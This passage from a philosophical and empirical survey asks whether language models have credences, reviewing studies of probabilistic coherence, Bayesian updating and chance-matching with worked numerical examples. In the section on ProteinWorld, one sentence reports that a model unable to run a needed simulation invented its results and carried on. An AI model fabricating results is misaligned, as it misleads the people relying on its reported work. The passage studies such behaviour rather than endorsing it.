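According to the converse theorem, an agent whose credences obey the axioms will never accept a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Each bet she accepts has an expected payoff of at least zero, calculated from her own credences. Expected payoffs add, so the bets together also have an expected payoff of at least zero. But an expected payoff is an average of the possible results, so it would be negative if every possible result were a loss.

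Neither theorem shows that incoherent credences are irrational. The textbook points out that someone might reward people for having incoherent credences, which would make those credences useful but no more reasonable. It defends the argument by imagining someone with the same beliefs who wants only money, so that we can't blame her losses on her desires. A researcher who only wants to measure incoherence can set this debate aside.

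### Arbitrage profit as a measure

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) treats a model's stated probabilities as prices and calculates how much a bettor could guarantee winning at them. The model never has to accept a bet, so the method doesn't assume the betting interpretation of credence.

Suppose the model has given event i the probability pᵢ. A bettor who stakes bᵢ on the event pays bᵢ × pᵢ and receives bᵢ if it happens. A negative stake is a bet against the event. She chooses her stakes to make her worst possible result as good as it can be:

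guaranteed profit = max over stakes of [ min over outcomes of Σ bᵢ × (tᵢ − pᵢ) ],

where tᵢ is 1 if event i happens in that outcome and 0 if it doesn't. Her stakes, ignoring minus signs, can add up to at most 1, because otherwise she could increase any profit without limit by betting more. Linear programming, a standard method for maximising a quantity under constraints of this kind, finds the exact answer. The profit is zero if and only if the model's probabilities are coherent.

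In one of their cases, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 that a share would fall the next day by no more than one standard deviation of its recent returns, 0.3833 that it would hold steady or rise by less than that, and 0.8167 that one or the other would happen. The first two figures add up to 0.7833, so the third is too high by 0.0334. The bettor buys a third of a ticket on each of the first two events, for 0.7833 / 3 = 0.2611, and sells a third of a ticket on the third, for 0.8167 / 3 = 0.2722. If she has to pay out on the ticket she sold, she receives the same amount from one of those she bought, so she keeps 0.0111 per unit staked whatever happens.

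The same number is also the distance between the model's answers and the nearest coherent set, where distance means the largest change to any single answer. Raising the first two figures by 0.0111 and lowering the third by 0.0111 makes them coherent, since 0.4111 + 0.3944 ≈ 0.8056. The model's answers were therefore about one percentage point away from coherence.

### What Andrews and Sarkar found

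Andrews and Sarkar used 100 stock-days, each consisting of a share and a date between August and December 2025. They showed the model the share's previous 60 daily returns, usually without its name. They divided the next day's return into four ranges: a large fall, a small fall, a small rise and a large rise. Each of the 14 ways to pick some but not all of these ranges defines an event, and in the basic version they asked about each event in a separate session. With all the variations, they collected 365,100 answers from 15 models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

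OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent model, with an average guaranteed profit of 0.002067 per unit staked. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent, with 0.1994. Interpreted as average distances from coherence, these figures are about 0.2 and 20 percentage points. Rounding can't explain even the smaller figure, because rounding answers to four decimal places can produce a profit of at most 0.00005.

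The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.9143, where 1 means identical rankings. Coherence doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a forecaster who is certain that every share will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent. The models differed much less in accuracy than in coherence, with Brier scores from 0.1966 to 0.2157, and some of them may have seen the actual returns in training.

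Questions with more logical connections produced more incoherence. Adding questions to a set can never lower the profit, because it only gives the bettor more choices. Andrews and Sarkar therefore also compared sets of eight questions that differed only in how tightly they were connected. The more tightly connected sets gave a profit 0.00097 higher when the questions linked two shares and 0.0021 higher when they linked two days. Both differences are small, but the second is as large as GPT-OSS-120B's whole profit in the basic version.

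Irrelevant remarks had a larger effect. Andrews and Sarkar added a short note from the user to the forecasting request, and most of the seven notes they tried made GPT-OSS-120B significantly less coherent, in some cases by a factor of about ten. Incoherence increased most when the user said they felt optimistic, or that they knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of around 70%. Mentioning a cup of coffee that morning also had an effect. A model could have treated the optimism as evidence and stayed coherent by raising its probabilities for rises and lowering those for falls to match. A note that pulled every answer towards 70% would make the answers incoherent, because an event and its complement can't both have probabilities close to 70%.

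The errors in the basic version were not mainly random. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five repetitions 95% of the time, and averaging the repetitions helped only a little. But when Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions in a single query, the incoherence almost vanished.

### Other tests

The first experiments used much weaker models. In *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* (2023), Betz and Richardson trained 60 small networks on an artificial language whose sentences only say that one thing ranks above or below another. Each network learned from texts by fifteen simulated authors, who were each consistent but disagreed with each other. Betz and Richardson took a network's degree of belief in "a is below b" to be the probability it gave to "below" when that word was blanked out. After training, the probabilities of a sentence and its negation added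 up to about 1, but the networks did badly on rules that connect several sentences. Some violated more than 15% of the constraints from transitivity, which limit how much one can doubt that a is below c while believing that a is below b and b is below c.

Betz and Richardson then had each network write new texts starting from its most confident sentences, and trained it on those texts. This made the networks' probabilities more coherent, and Betz and Richardson concluded that suitably trained language models can be agents with rational degrees of belief. But they had decided at the start to call the probability of the missing word a degree of belief, and the experiment did not test whether it was one.

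In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) found that models trained on ordinary text often broke the rules of probability in the same systematic ways as people. When the researchers asked a model about the same event repeatedly, its answers varied most for events it put near 50% and least for those near 0% or 100%, as people's do.

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Daniel Paleka and colleagues also used a trader's guaranteed profit, but their trader corrects forecasts and earns points under a scoring rule based on logarithms. If F is the forecast for an event and G the forecast for its negation, the profit is

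−2 log( √(F(1 − G)) + √((1 − F)G) ).

The logarithmic measure gives more weight to errors near certainty. Suppose one model gives 0.6 to an event and 0.6 to its negation, and another gives 0.9 and 0.3. Both pairs add up to 1.2, and the profit in Andrews and Sarkar's sense is 0.1 for both. The logarithmic measure is 0.041 for the first pair and 0.067 for the second. The forecasts for the negation imply probabilities of 0.4 and 0.7 for the event, and 0.9 and 0.7 are further apart as odds than 0.6 and 0.4. Like Andrews and Sarkar, Paleka and colleagues found that the more coherent models were also more accurate.

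Such errors occur even in Jev, a commercial model built to answer questions with probabilities instead of text. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested it on 160 classification problems, each with three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. The sum of Jev's probabilities for "the label is X" and "the label is not X" differed from 1 by 0.064 on average, about five times as much as random variation between repeated answers could explain. The errors were larger across all three labels. When asked about each label separately, Jev gave probabilities that added up to 1.14 on average, and to more than 1 in 159 of the 160 problems.

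The most demanding test is also the most recent. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave seven models short sets of records and asked about something that the records didn't state. In one problem, three sources report on whether a textile plant will close, and the model has to judge from their track records how reliable they are. The correct probability that one of them, a newspaper, is a careful source is 0.258. The plant will close with probability 0.114 if the newspaper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. The law of total probability therefore fixes the overall probability of closure:

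0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

Potash asked for each of these numbers in a separate conversation and compared the model's direct answer about the plant with the answer implied by its other figures. Across all the problems, the two differed by an average of only 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. The other five models did worse. When the records gave every number, all seven models were almost perfectly coherent on the simpler kinds of problem, but some made large errors when the records used words such as "usually" and the question combined several claims. On those problems, Claude Haiku 5.5's average gap was large enough to turn a probability of 50% into 69%. Writing out more reasoning didn't make a model more coherent. In all seven models, the answers with larger gaps were further from the truth.

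In these studies, models do better on a statement and its negation than on questions that combine several possibilities, although negation still caused trouble for Jev's rival in the study by Li and colleagues. The studies also all find that incoherence is a warning sign of inaccuracy, partly because two conflicting answers can't both be right. A good result for one model on one kind of question is little evidence of good results for other models or on harder questions.

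### What incoherence shows about credences

If these results showed that language models have no credences, similar results would show that people have none either. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) compared GPT-5 with 553 Americans who, shortly before the 2020 presidential election, had judged how likely Joe Biden and Donald Trump were to win various states. For each state, the two candidates' probabilities should add up to 1, but the people's sums were off by 0.248 on average. When they judged the four possible outcomes for a pair of states, their sums were off by 1.25 on average, so the sums must often have been above 2. In 58.5% of their judgements about two results both happening, they rated the combination as more likely than one of the results alone. GPT-5 did this in 18.8% of cases.

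| Who answered | Average gap between 1 and the sum for a claim and its negation | Earlier answers in view or in memory |
|---|---|---|
| People, on US states | 0.248 | Yes |
| GPT-5, on US states | 0.00004 | Yes |
| Qwen3.8-27B, from next-token probabilities | 0.293 | No |
| Qwen3.8-27B, from stated probabilities | 0.122 | No |
| Jev | 0.064 | No |

The tasks were different, so small differences in this table aren't meaningful. But most of these models did better than voters who answered the questions in one sitting. Gaps of this size don't show that a language model has no degrees of belief, unless they also show that these voters had none about the election.

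People's stated probabilities may also be less coherent than their credences. Zhu and Griffiths explain their results with the Bayesian sampler, a model in which people estimate a probability by calling a few instances to mind and then move the result towards the middle of the scale. Suppose a voter's credence that a candidate will win Ohio is 0.2, her credence that he will win both Ohio and Michigan is 0.15, and she reports (hits + 1) / (instances + 2), where hits are the instances in which the event happens. If she calls eight instances to mind for Ohio, her average report is (8 × 0.2 + 1) / 10 = 0.26. Winning both states is harder to imagine, so she calls only three instances to mind, and her average report is (3 × 0.15 + 1) / 5 = 0.29. Her average report is therefore higher for both states than for Ohio alone, even though her credences are coherent.

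Li and colleagues found direct evidence that incoherence in a language model can depend on how researchers extract its probabilities. They asked Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary language model, the same questions as Jev. When they used the probability of "yes" as the next word, the model gave less than 50% to both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. When they asked it to write down probabilities, it more often gave over 50% to both.

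Goldstein suggests another possible explanation, that each conversation contains its own coherent agent. GPT-OSS-120B's near-perfect coherence within a single query fits this. But if the sessions were agents with different opinions, we would expect them to disagree about the same question, and the model's answers to any one question hardly changed from session to session. The conflicts were between its answers to different questions.

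Some kinds of incoherence do count against credences. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, describes a training text by two authors who write equally often. One asserts a claim and the other denies it. Suppose the first writes 60% of the formal passages and 40% of the casual ones. A perfect predictor will give the claim a probability of 0.6 after a formal question and 0.4 after a casual one. Someone who buys a bet on the claim at 0.4 and sells it at 0.6 is certain to make 0.2. Goldstein's argument that incoherence is unavoidable depends on how a model turns its probabilities into answers, but here the probabilities themselves conflict, even though the predictor has made no mistake. They reflect which author is likely to be writing, so they are not credences in the claim. The effect of the coffee note looks similar, since the note is irrelevant to the share price but may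 well be evidence about what sort of text comes next.

It matters whether a model's errors depend on the wording of the question. Potash put some of his questions in three different ways. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were equally incoherent on average, but most of GLM's errors changed with the wording, while many of Gemini's stayed the same. Potash considers Gemini's kind of error more serious for anyone building a system out of the model's judgements, because asking again won't remove it. GLM's kind may be more serious for the question of whether a model has credences. An agent can have stable credences that don't fit together, as many people do, but if a number changes whenever someone rephrases the question, it is harder to say what opinion it expresses.

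### What coherence shows about credences

Andrews and Sarkar warn that they measure a model's responses, which "may or may not correspond to 'true' model beliefs". This applies to good results as much as to bad ones, because a model can produce coherent answers in several ways without having beliefs.

The simplest explanation for coherent answers is arithmetic. When GPT-5 scored almost perfectly on the election questions, it had access to its last seven answers. Imannezhad and colleagues asked the six questions about single states first, so GPT-5 still had its figure for the first candidate when asked about the second, and could subtract it from 100. Those answers were no longer available by the time most of the questions about two states came up, and GPT-5 made more errors on these. Arithmetic could also explain GPT-OSS-120B's success with 14 questions in one query.

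Training can also produce coherence directly. Dragonevskiy trained models against a bettor who looked for guaranteed profits, which reduced the profits available from a claim and its negation by a factor of about 100. But half of the runs produced a model that gave uninformative answers. A model that gives 50% to every claim and to its negation offers no guaranteed profit on such pairs, and Li and colleagues note that answering 1/3 for each label and 2/3 for its negation would pass all their tests. Adding a reward for calibration solved the problem of uninformative answers in the smaller models. In a model with 7 billion parameters, incoherence fell almost to zero, but the model became nearly certain of its answers to most questions. Dragonevskiy proposes defining understanding by the absence of guaranteed profits, but accepts that coherence is not enough for knowledge. Passing a coherence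 test is weak evidence that a model has credences if engineers trained it specifically to pass that test.

The results of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on Potash's verbal problems are the hardest to dismiss. Neither model could see its other answers, and neither had figures to copy for how reliable a careful source is. The names were invented, so the models could not have memorised the answers. A model would be coherent if it formed one view of how reliable each source is and answered every question from that view. It would also be coherent if it translated "almost always correct" into the same percentage in every conversation and then applied the same formula. A person might form her opinion that way, and we would still call the result her credence if she went on to rely on it. Potash's questions end when the model has given its number, so they don't test whether anything else the model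 does depends on that number.

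## Tests of response to evidence and to known chances

Coherence tests don't check whether a model's probabilities change properly with new evidence or match known chances. Researchers have often tested whether models update as Bayes' rule requires. Few have directly tested whether models' probabilities match known chances, although some experiments with dice and coins come close.

### Comparing an update with Bayes' rule

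A researcher can test an update without knowing the right answer, by comparing the model's figures with each other. In this invented version of the Bergen example, she asks for each figure in a separate conversation. The model gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.60. It also says that black clouds gather on 90% of evenings before a rainy day and on 30% of evenings before a dry one. She then tells it that black clouds have gathered this evening, and asks about rain again. By its own figures, it should answer

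0.60 × 0.90 / (0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.30) = 0.82.

Suppose the model answers 0.75, which is a move in the right direction but not far enough. The odds of rain were 0.60 to 0.40, or 1.5 to 1. The clouds are three times as likely before rain as before dry weather, so the odds should have tripled to 4.5. An answer of 0.75 means odds of 3, so they only doubled. On a logarithmic scale, the model moved 63% of the distance (log 2 / log 3).

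The shortfall needn't be irrational, because the model has learned only that a user reported clouds. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) tests this kind of difference by presenting the same news either as something the model has "learned" or as something "someone said". The comparison with Bayes' rule also doesn't show whether the figures correspond to internal states. *BASIL* (2025), which uses the comparison to study how far models give in to their users' opinions, explicitly doesn't assume that they do.

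### The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, made the comparison with next-token probabilities. Their networks had learned only to predict text and had no further training as assistants. In one example, a speaker is about to name a favourite author. The prior is the probability that the network gives to "Jane Austen" or "William Shakespeare" as the next words. The evidence is a remark by the speaker about preferring to read social observers. To get the likelihoods, the researchers put the author's name first and look up the probability of the remark. To get the posterior, they put the remark first and look up the probability of each name. They then calculate

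expected update = log [ P(remark | Austen) / P(remark | Shakespeare) ],

observed update = log [ P(Austen | remark) / P(Shakespeare | remark) ] − log [ P(Austen) / P(Shakespeare) ].

Under Bayes' rule, the observed update equals the expected update. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the two, calculated here across 6,460 combinations of a pair of answers, a piece of evidence and a preceding conversation. The slope is how much the observed update grows when the expected update grows by 1. The table gives the smaller and the larger model that Imran and colleagues list for each family, all from before 2025.

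| Model family | Billions of parameters | Coefficient | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 and 1.61 | 0.477 and 0.595 | 0.351 and 0.329 |
| Pythia | 0.21 and 12.00 | 0.505 and 0.681 | 0.340 and 0.396 |
| Falcon 3 | 1.67 and 10.31 | 0.594 and 0.688 | 0.295 and 0.352 |
| Llama 3 | 1.24 and 8.03 | 0.658 and 0.739 | 0.381 and 0.457 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.09 and 14.77 | 0.667 and 0.743 | 0.390 and 0.482 |

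Across all the models tested, larger models had higher coefficients, with a correlation of 0.906 between the coefficient and the logarithm of the number of parameters. But the coefficient is itself a correlation, so it doesn't measure the overall size of the updates. A model that always updated a tenth as far as it should would score a perfect 1. The slopes show that every model updated less than half as far as its own likelihoods required. Imran and colleagues don't know why, but they suspect it is connected to how improbable the evidence sentences were compared with the names.

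It is also unclear whose opinion the probabilities represent. The network predicts what a speaker will say, so its probability for "Jane Austen" is at best a credence about the speaker's taste. A network could learn from its training text that people who like social observers tend to name Austen, and update in this way without using the result for anything else. Imran and colleagues acknowledge that these probabilities may not match any belief that guides action.

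### Updating with and without reasoning

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, compared models that answered at once with models that reasoned first, using two tasks. In Twenty Questions, the model asks yes-or-no questions to identify an animal. The researchers applied Bayes' rule to the model's own estimates of how likely each answer would be for each animal, then compared the resulting posterior with the probabilities the model gave. The other task, ProteinWorld, uses fictional proteins and laboratory tests, so memorised facts are no help. The prompt supplies the prior and every probability needed to calculate the posterior.

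They measured the error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of p × log(p/q) over all the hypotheses, where p is the Bayesian probability and q is the model's. In the Bergen example, where Bayes' rule gives 0.82 and the model's probability is 0.75, the divergence is about 0.013. At a model probability of 0.50, it would be about 0.22. The divergence is especially large when a model rules out a hypothesis too early.

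Without reasoning, all five open models tested did badly on both tasks. The newer ones often picked the right protein but gave it too much or too little probability. A Bayesian program that chose its own experiments ended up giving the right answer a probability more than 30 percentage points higher, on average, than the models did. When the three models with a reasoning mode used it, their errors on the simple version of ProteinWorld almost vanished. One of them, Gemma-4-31B, was also mostly consistent over ten rounds of Twenty Questions.

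In a harder version of ProteinWorld, no exact formula gives the posterior. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised that it needed to run a simulation but had no way to run one, so it invented the results and carried on. When it could write and run Python code, it ran the simulation and came close to the Bayesian posterior.

The success on ProteinWorld is impressive as calculation but weak evidence of credences. The models wrote out Bayes' rule, and their remaining errors were mostly in arithmetic. A person can work out on paper what someone else's assumptions imply without believing the answer. Evidence that comes without numbers is a better test of an agent's own opinion. In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain tested Llama-3.1-70B, a model from 2024, on poker hands, where an opponent's bets are evidence about the opponent's cards. The model's probabilities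 were closer to those implied by the visible cards alone than to those implied by the cards and bets together.

### Why the verdicts differ

In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) tested several ways for a model to take in evidence. They measured each method's deviation from a Bayesian update, a quantity they call the information processing gap. Filbry and colleagues describe the benchmark as the product of the model's own priors and likelihoods over four fixed hypotheses. Some methods gave nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb.

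Some of the disagreement between studies comes from how they score answers. Suppose a model starts at even odds and receives four independent pieces of evidence, each of which should triple the odds. Bayes' rule gives odds of 81 to 1, or a probability of 0.99. A model that always moves half as far as it should on the log-odds scale reaches only 9 to 1, or 0.90. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient doesn't penalise this shortfall, but the Kullback–Leibler divergence does. The studies also differ in which numbers they treat as the model's opinion, and a model's next-token probabilities can respond to evidence differently from the figures it states after reasoning.

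Chen and colleagues also found that the rule of thumb often led to better performance than exact Bayesian calculation. They conclude that the models' probabilities misdescribe the world. Suppose, for example, that two newspapers report that a factory will close, but the second copied the story from the first. Either report alone would multiply the odds of closure by 4. If a model starts at even odds and treats the reports as independent, exact calculation gives odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of 0.94. The correct answer is 4 to 1, or 0.80, because the second report adds nothing. A model that moved only half as far in log odds as its stated likelihoods required would also say 0.80.

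This result isn't a defense of the hypothesis that the model has credences and updates them properly, because the rule for evidence concerns the agent's own conditional credences, accurate or not. But the model's real opinion may take the copying into account, and the likelihoods it gives when asked about each report separately may measure that opinion poorly. A mismatch between the posterior and the elicited likelihoods could come from a faulty update or faulty elicitation, and the comparison alone can't show which.

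### How much evidence stands behind a probability

Two people with the same credence may need different amounts of evidence to change it. An observer who starts with no opinion about a coin's chance of heads and then sees k heads in n tosses should give the next head a probability of (k + 1) / (n + 2). This is 0.50 after one head in two tosses and after twenty heads in forty. Another head raises it to 0.60 in the first case but only to 0.51 in the second.

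Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, measured how firmly models hold such probabilities. They gave nine open models, with 8 to 397 billion parameters, either a list of tosses or a summary of the list, such as 16 heads and 48 tails. They then added new tosses and calculated

weight = number of new tosses × (influence of the old evidence / influence of the new tosses).

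If a model's answer depends four times as much on the old evidence as on 16 new tosses, the old evidence has the weight of 16 × 4 = 64 tosses. A Bayesian observer would give 64 old tosses exactly that weight, whether she saw them one by one or read the totals. For the nine models, the 64 tosses had the weight of between 20 and 53 tosses when presented as a list, and between 9 and 151 when presented as a summary. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest.

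The wording of the question mattered too. Li, Wu and colleagues asked either for the expected number of heads in the next hundred tosses or for the probability of heads on the next toss. A Bayesian observer would give the same percentage for both. For Qwen3.5-397B, a summary of 64 tosses counted as 9 tosses when the question was about the next hundred and as 25 when it was about the next one.

Three of the models also answered after reasoning. They wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and calculated from the total. They then gave the 64 tosses the weight of 58 to 67 tosses, whether the tosses were listed or summarized. When a model miscounted, its answer followed the wrong count. Among commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight close to 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the list. The replies don't show whether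 these models also calculated from written counts, and Claude Opus 5.5's reasoning can't be switched off.

Li, Wu and colleagues propose that the open models keep no record of how much evidence supports an answer, and work that amount out again from the text each time. People also weigh evidence badly. In 1992 the psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky found that people's confidence depends more on how strongly evidence points one way than on how much of it there is. But if how readily a model revises its probability depends on which of two equivalent questions comes next, its current probability is a poor guide to any lasting opinion about the coin.

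### Predictable drift

Bayes' rule has another consequence, which researchers can test without eliciting likelihoods. An agent who updates by the rule can't expect her credence to rise or fall on average. In the earlier die example, a six would raise your credence in the trick die from 0.5 to 6/7, and any other number would reduce it to 0. You expect a six with probability 7/12, so your average credence after the throw is 7/12 × 6/7 = 0.5, the same as before the throw. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale.

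*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) uses the property to study how models' opinions change while they reason. A second model, such as GPT-4o, reads the reasoning and assigns one probability to the view expressed at the start and another to the view expressed at the end. The Martingale Score is the slope of the best-fit line when the change in probability is plotted against the starting probability. For example, if answers that start at 0.8 end at 0.86 on average, and answers that start at 0.2 end at 0.14, the score is (0.06 + 0.06) / (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.2. A positive score means opinions tend to become more extreme.

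The researchers found positive scores across model families, including GPT, Llama, DeepSeek and Gemini, on forecasts, disputed questions of value and decisions about academic papers. Higher scores were associated with less accurate forecasts. They call the pattern belief entrenchment, though they say they use "belief" loosely.

Entrenchment isn't the only possible explanation. The property concerns what the agent herself expects, whereas the score compares changes across many questions. Suppose a cautious forecaster gives 70% to claims that turn out to be true 90% of the time. As good evidence comes in, her probabilities for these claims will rise on average, even if she applies Bayes' rule perfectly. The second model may also rate a tentative opening as less confident than an emphatic conclusion when both express the same opinion. A score of zero wouldn't establish Bayesian updating, because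 a model that never changed its opinion would also score zero.

*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) reads probabilities directly from the network, so it doesn't need the second model. A model answers the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, and each answer is added to the text for the next round. The model's own answers give it no new information about the world, but its probabilities still drift in the early rounds.

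Another test compares how much an agent's probabilities move with how much her uncertainty falls. In the usual version, movement is the square of the change in probability, and uncertainty is p × (1 − p), which is largest at 0.5. A Bayesian agent expects movement to equal the reduction in uncertainty, and in the die example both average 0.179. If movement is regularly larger, the agent is overreacting or changing her mind back and forth. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applied this test and the Martingale Score to models choosing experiments. The models' stated probabilities moved most after the first results, and later changes were closer to the Bayesian standard. The paper attributes this pattern to the first results overwriting most of the models' priors.

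### Dice, coins and stated chances

Researchers can use known chances to test whether the probability a model assigns is correct, not just whether it changes correctly in response to evidence. Lewis's Principal Principle requires credence to match known chance, so the credence that a fair die will land on any given face should be 1/6.

*Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models* (Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues, 2024) compares the probabilities that models choose in a multiple-choice test with those implied by how they complete a story. For example, a model might choose the probability that two dice add up to 7, or finish a sentence that reports the total. The revised version of the paper tests ten open models from 2024 and 2025.

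The models usually chose the right answer in the test, but their completions often didn't match it. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B received statistics that made burnout the most likely diagnosis for a hospital worker, at about 15%, with anxiety at about 11%. In a multiple-choice question, it chose the correct 11% for anxiety with near certainty. When completing a sentence naming the most likely diagnosis, it gave "anxiety" a probability of 99%. It then wrote out the right percentages for both conditions and still concluded that anxiety was more likely.

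The dice experiments come close to testing both halves of Lewis's principle, although the researchers didn't design them for this. In some stories, the same fair die has already been thrown once. That result is admissible evidence, so it shouldn't affect a credence about the next throw. For a single throw, Llama-3.3-70B gave each face a probability close to 1/6, but after an earlier throw it favoured or avoided the number that had come up. The other models behaved similarly.

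Other stories include information about the throw the model has to predict, such as that the result is greater than 3. This is inadmissible evidence, and it should change the answer. Every model favoured the correct result when the evidence left only one possibility, but the models often favoured an unlikely result when it left several. For instance, if two dice add up to more than 7, the most likely total is 8, with a probability of 5/15.

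These errors don't show that the models have the wrong credences. A novelist who knows that a die is fair may still avoid writing two sixes in a row, because the repetition would look odd. A network that predicts stories well should predict this habit, so its next-token probabilities needn't match the chances. Mondal and colleagues also found that models strongly favour whichever option comes first. The models gave option A a probability between 0.72 and 0.99 when the prompt described options A and B as equally likely.

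Li, Wu and colleagues also gave their models stated chances. In one version, the prompt included a source's reported probability of heads and the source's past accuracy. The three smallest models tended to repeat the reported figure when they stated an estimate, but the figure had much less effect on their predictions of the next toss. In Llama-3.1-8B, raising the reported probability by 10 percentage points raised the next-token probability of heads by 0.1 points, while raising the proportion of heads in a list of 64 tosses by 10 points raised it by 7.4 points. In some of the larger models, the stated estimates and the next-toss predictions were closer together.

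Another version told the model to assume a particular probability of heads. Someone certain of the chance would ignore any later tosses, since these are admissible evidence. Four of the six models in this part of the study changed their estimates in response to new tosses when asked about the next toss, but none of the models whose answers could be tested did so when asked about the next hundred. The instruction may not have been a fair test of credence, because a model can accept a probability for a task, in Lennertz's sense, without believing it.

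Other coin experiments do not test the principle. *BayesBench* (2026) includes a prompt that describes the coin as fair, but its main experiments use a prompt that leaves the coin's bias unknown.

### A stricter test of the Principal Principle

A model that repeats a stated chance may only be copying it. Varying the chance doesn't rule this out, because a program that copies will match every figure. A better experiment adds information that would mislead such a program, and uses cases where the right answer changes.

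Suppose a machine repeatedly draws a ball from an urn of 50 and puts it back. The prompt should say that every ball is equally likely to be drawn because, as *Fine-Tuning in the Context of Bayesian Theory Testing* (2017) points out, the chances depend on how the draw works, not just on what the urn contains. A witness who sees every ball names its colour correctly 90% of the time, whichever colour it is. The figures in this invented example are the probabilities of red that the Principal Principle and Bayes' rule require.

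| Added information | 10 of 50 balls are red | 30 of 50 balls are red |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 8 of the last 20 balls were red | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| The witness says the previous ball was red | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| The witness says this ball is red | 0.69 | 0.93 |

A model that carelessly relied on the record of 8 red balls in 20 would shift its probability towards 40%, upwards for one urn and downwards for the other. The record is a little surprising for both urns, but not enough to cast doubt on the count. The witness's two statements use almost the same words, so a model that reacts to any mention of red will get one of them wrong. Only the statement about this ball is inadmissible, and by Bayes' rule it raises the probability from 0.20 to 0.20 × 0.90 / (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.10) = 0.69.

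A model's credences could reasonably depart from the table if it is not certain that the description of the urn is accurate. If its credence that the urn contains 10 red balls is 0.9, and its credence in red would otherwise be 0.50, then its overall credence in red should be 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.23. The researcher should therefore ask the model, in a separate conversation, how likely the description is to be accurate.

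She should also ask for choices in conversations where the model hasn't stated a probability. For example, it could choose between a prize if this ball is red and the same prize if a ball from a second urn is red, where 40 of the 50 balls are red. An agent who wants the prize should choose the second urn except when the first urn has 30 red balls and the witness says that this ball is red, because this ball then has a 0.93 probability of being red, against 0.80 for a ball from the second urn. If a model's reports changed as the table requires but its choices did not, the reports would probably be answers to a textbook exercise. If both changed correctly, the model might still have worked out the same formula twice, so the test is worth repeating without letting the model reason before it answers.

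### The matching method

The same kind of choice can measure a credence in an event with no known chance. The researcher offers the model a prize if it rains in Bergen tomorrow, or the same prize if a ball from an urn of 100 is red. She varies the number of red balls until the model is indifferent. If p is its credence in rain and r is the share of red balls, then at that point

p × U(prize) + (1 − p) × U(nothing) = r × U(prize) + (1 − r) × U(nothing).

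So p = r however much the agent wants the prize, provided she wants it at all. Suppose the model chooses the rain prize when the urn has 65 red balls or fewer, and the urn when it has 70 or more. Its credence in rain is then between 0.65 and 0.70.

The matching method avoids two problems with ticket prices. The woman who owned £1 had different break-even prices for buying and selling a ticket on rain, although her credence was 0.5. With this method, she is indifferent at 50 red balls. Doubts about payment also cancel out if they apply equally to both bets. Someone with a credence of 0.7 in rain who thinks the researcher has a 0.8 chance of paying in either case compares 0.7 × 0.8 with r × 0.8, where r is the chance of drawing a red ball, and is indifferent when r is 0.7.

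However, the prize must be worth the same whether or not it rains. Ben has a credence of 0.75 in rain, but a pound is worth half as much to him when it rains. A pound if it rains is therefore worth 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 to him, and a pound if the ball is red is worth r × (0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1) = 0.625r. He is indifferent when r is 0.6, the same wrong figure that his ticket price gave. Cleo, whose credence is 3/7, is also indifferent at 0.6. It is hard to say what prize would be worth the same to a language model whether or not it rains.

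It is also hard to tell whether a model wants any prize. If it is indifferent, it has no reason to prefer either option, and its choices will reflect something else, such as which option comes first. Showing the options in both orders helps reveal this. The researcher can also replace the prize with a penalty. An agent who wants to avoid the penalty should prefer the urn when it has few red balls and the rain option when it has many, and should switch at the same number as before.

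Many people prefer a gamble with known odds to one without, and a model may have learned this preference from human text. The researcher can test for this preference by also offering a prize for no rain. If the matching shares are 0.60 for rain and 0.30 for no rain, they add up to 0.90 rather than 1, which suggests the model is favouring the urn. Incoherent credences would give the same result, so the test can't distinguish between the two explanations.

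The urn also gives the model a number to compare against, the share of red balls. The model might estimate the probability of rain as a percentage and pick the option with the higher number, even if it did not use the percentage in any other decision. The matching method would then measure the stated probability again. The method also assumes that the model's credence in red equals the share of red balls, so a researcher who uses it should first check that the model follows the Principal Principle.

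## Tests of whether bets and decisions follow stated probabilities

If a model's stated probability expresses a credence, it should help explain what the model does. The simplest check is to ask for a probability in one conversation and offer a bet in another. Suppose a model gives a 70% probability of rain in Bergen, and a researcher then offers it a choice between two tickets. The first costs 60p and pays £1 if it rains, and the second costs 40p and pays £1 if it doesn't. By the model's own figure, the first ticket is worth 70p and the second 30p, so it should buy the first. If it buys the second, its bet is inconsistent with its stated probability.

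### Betting against one's own forecast

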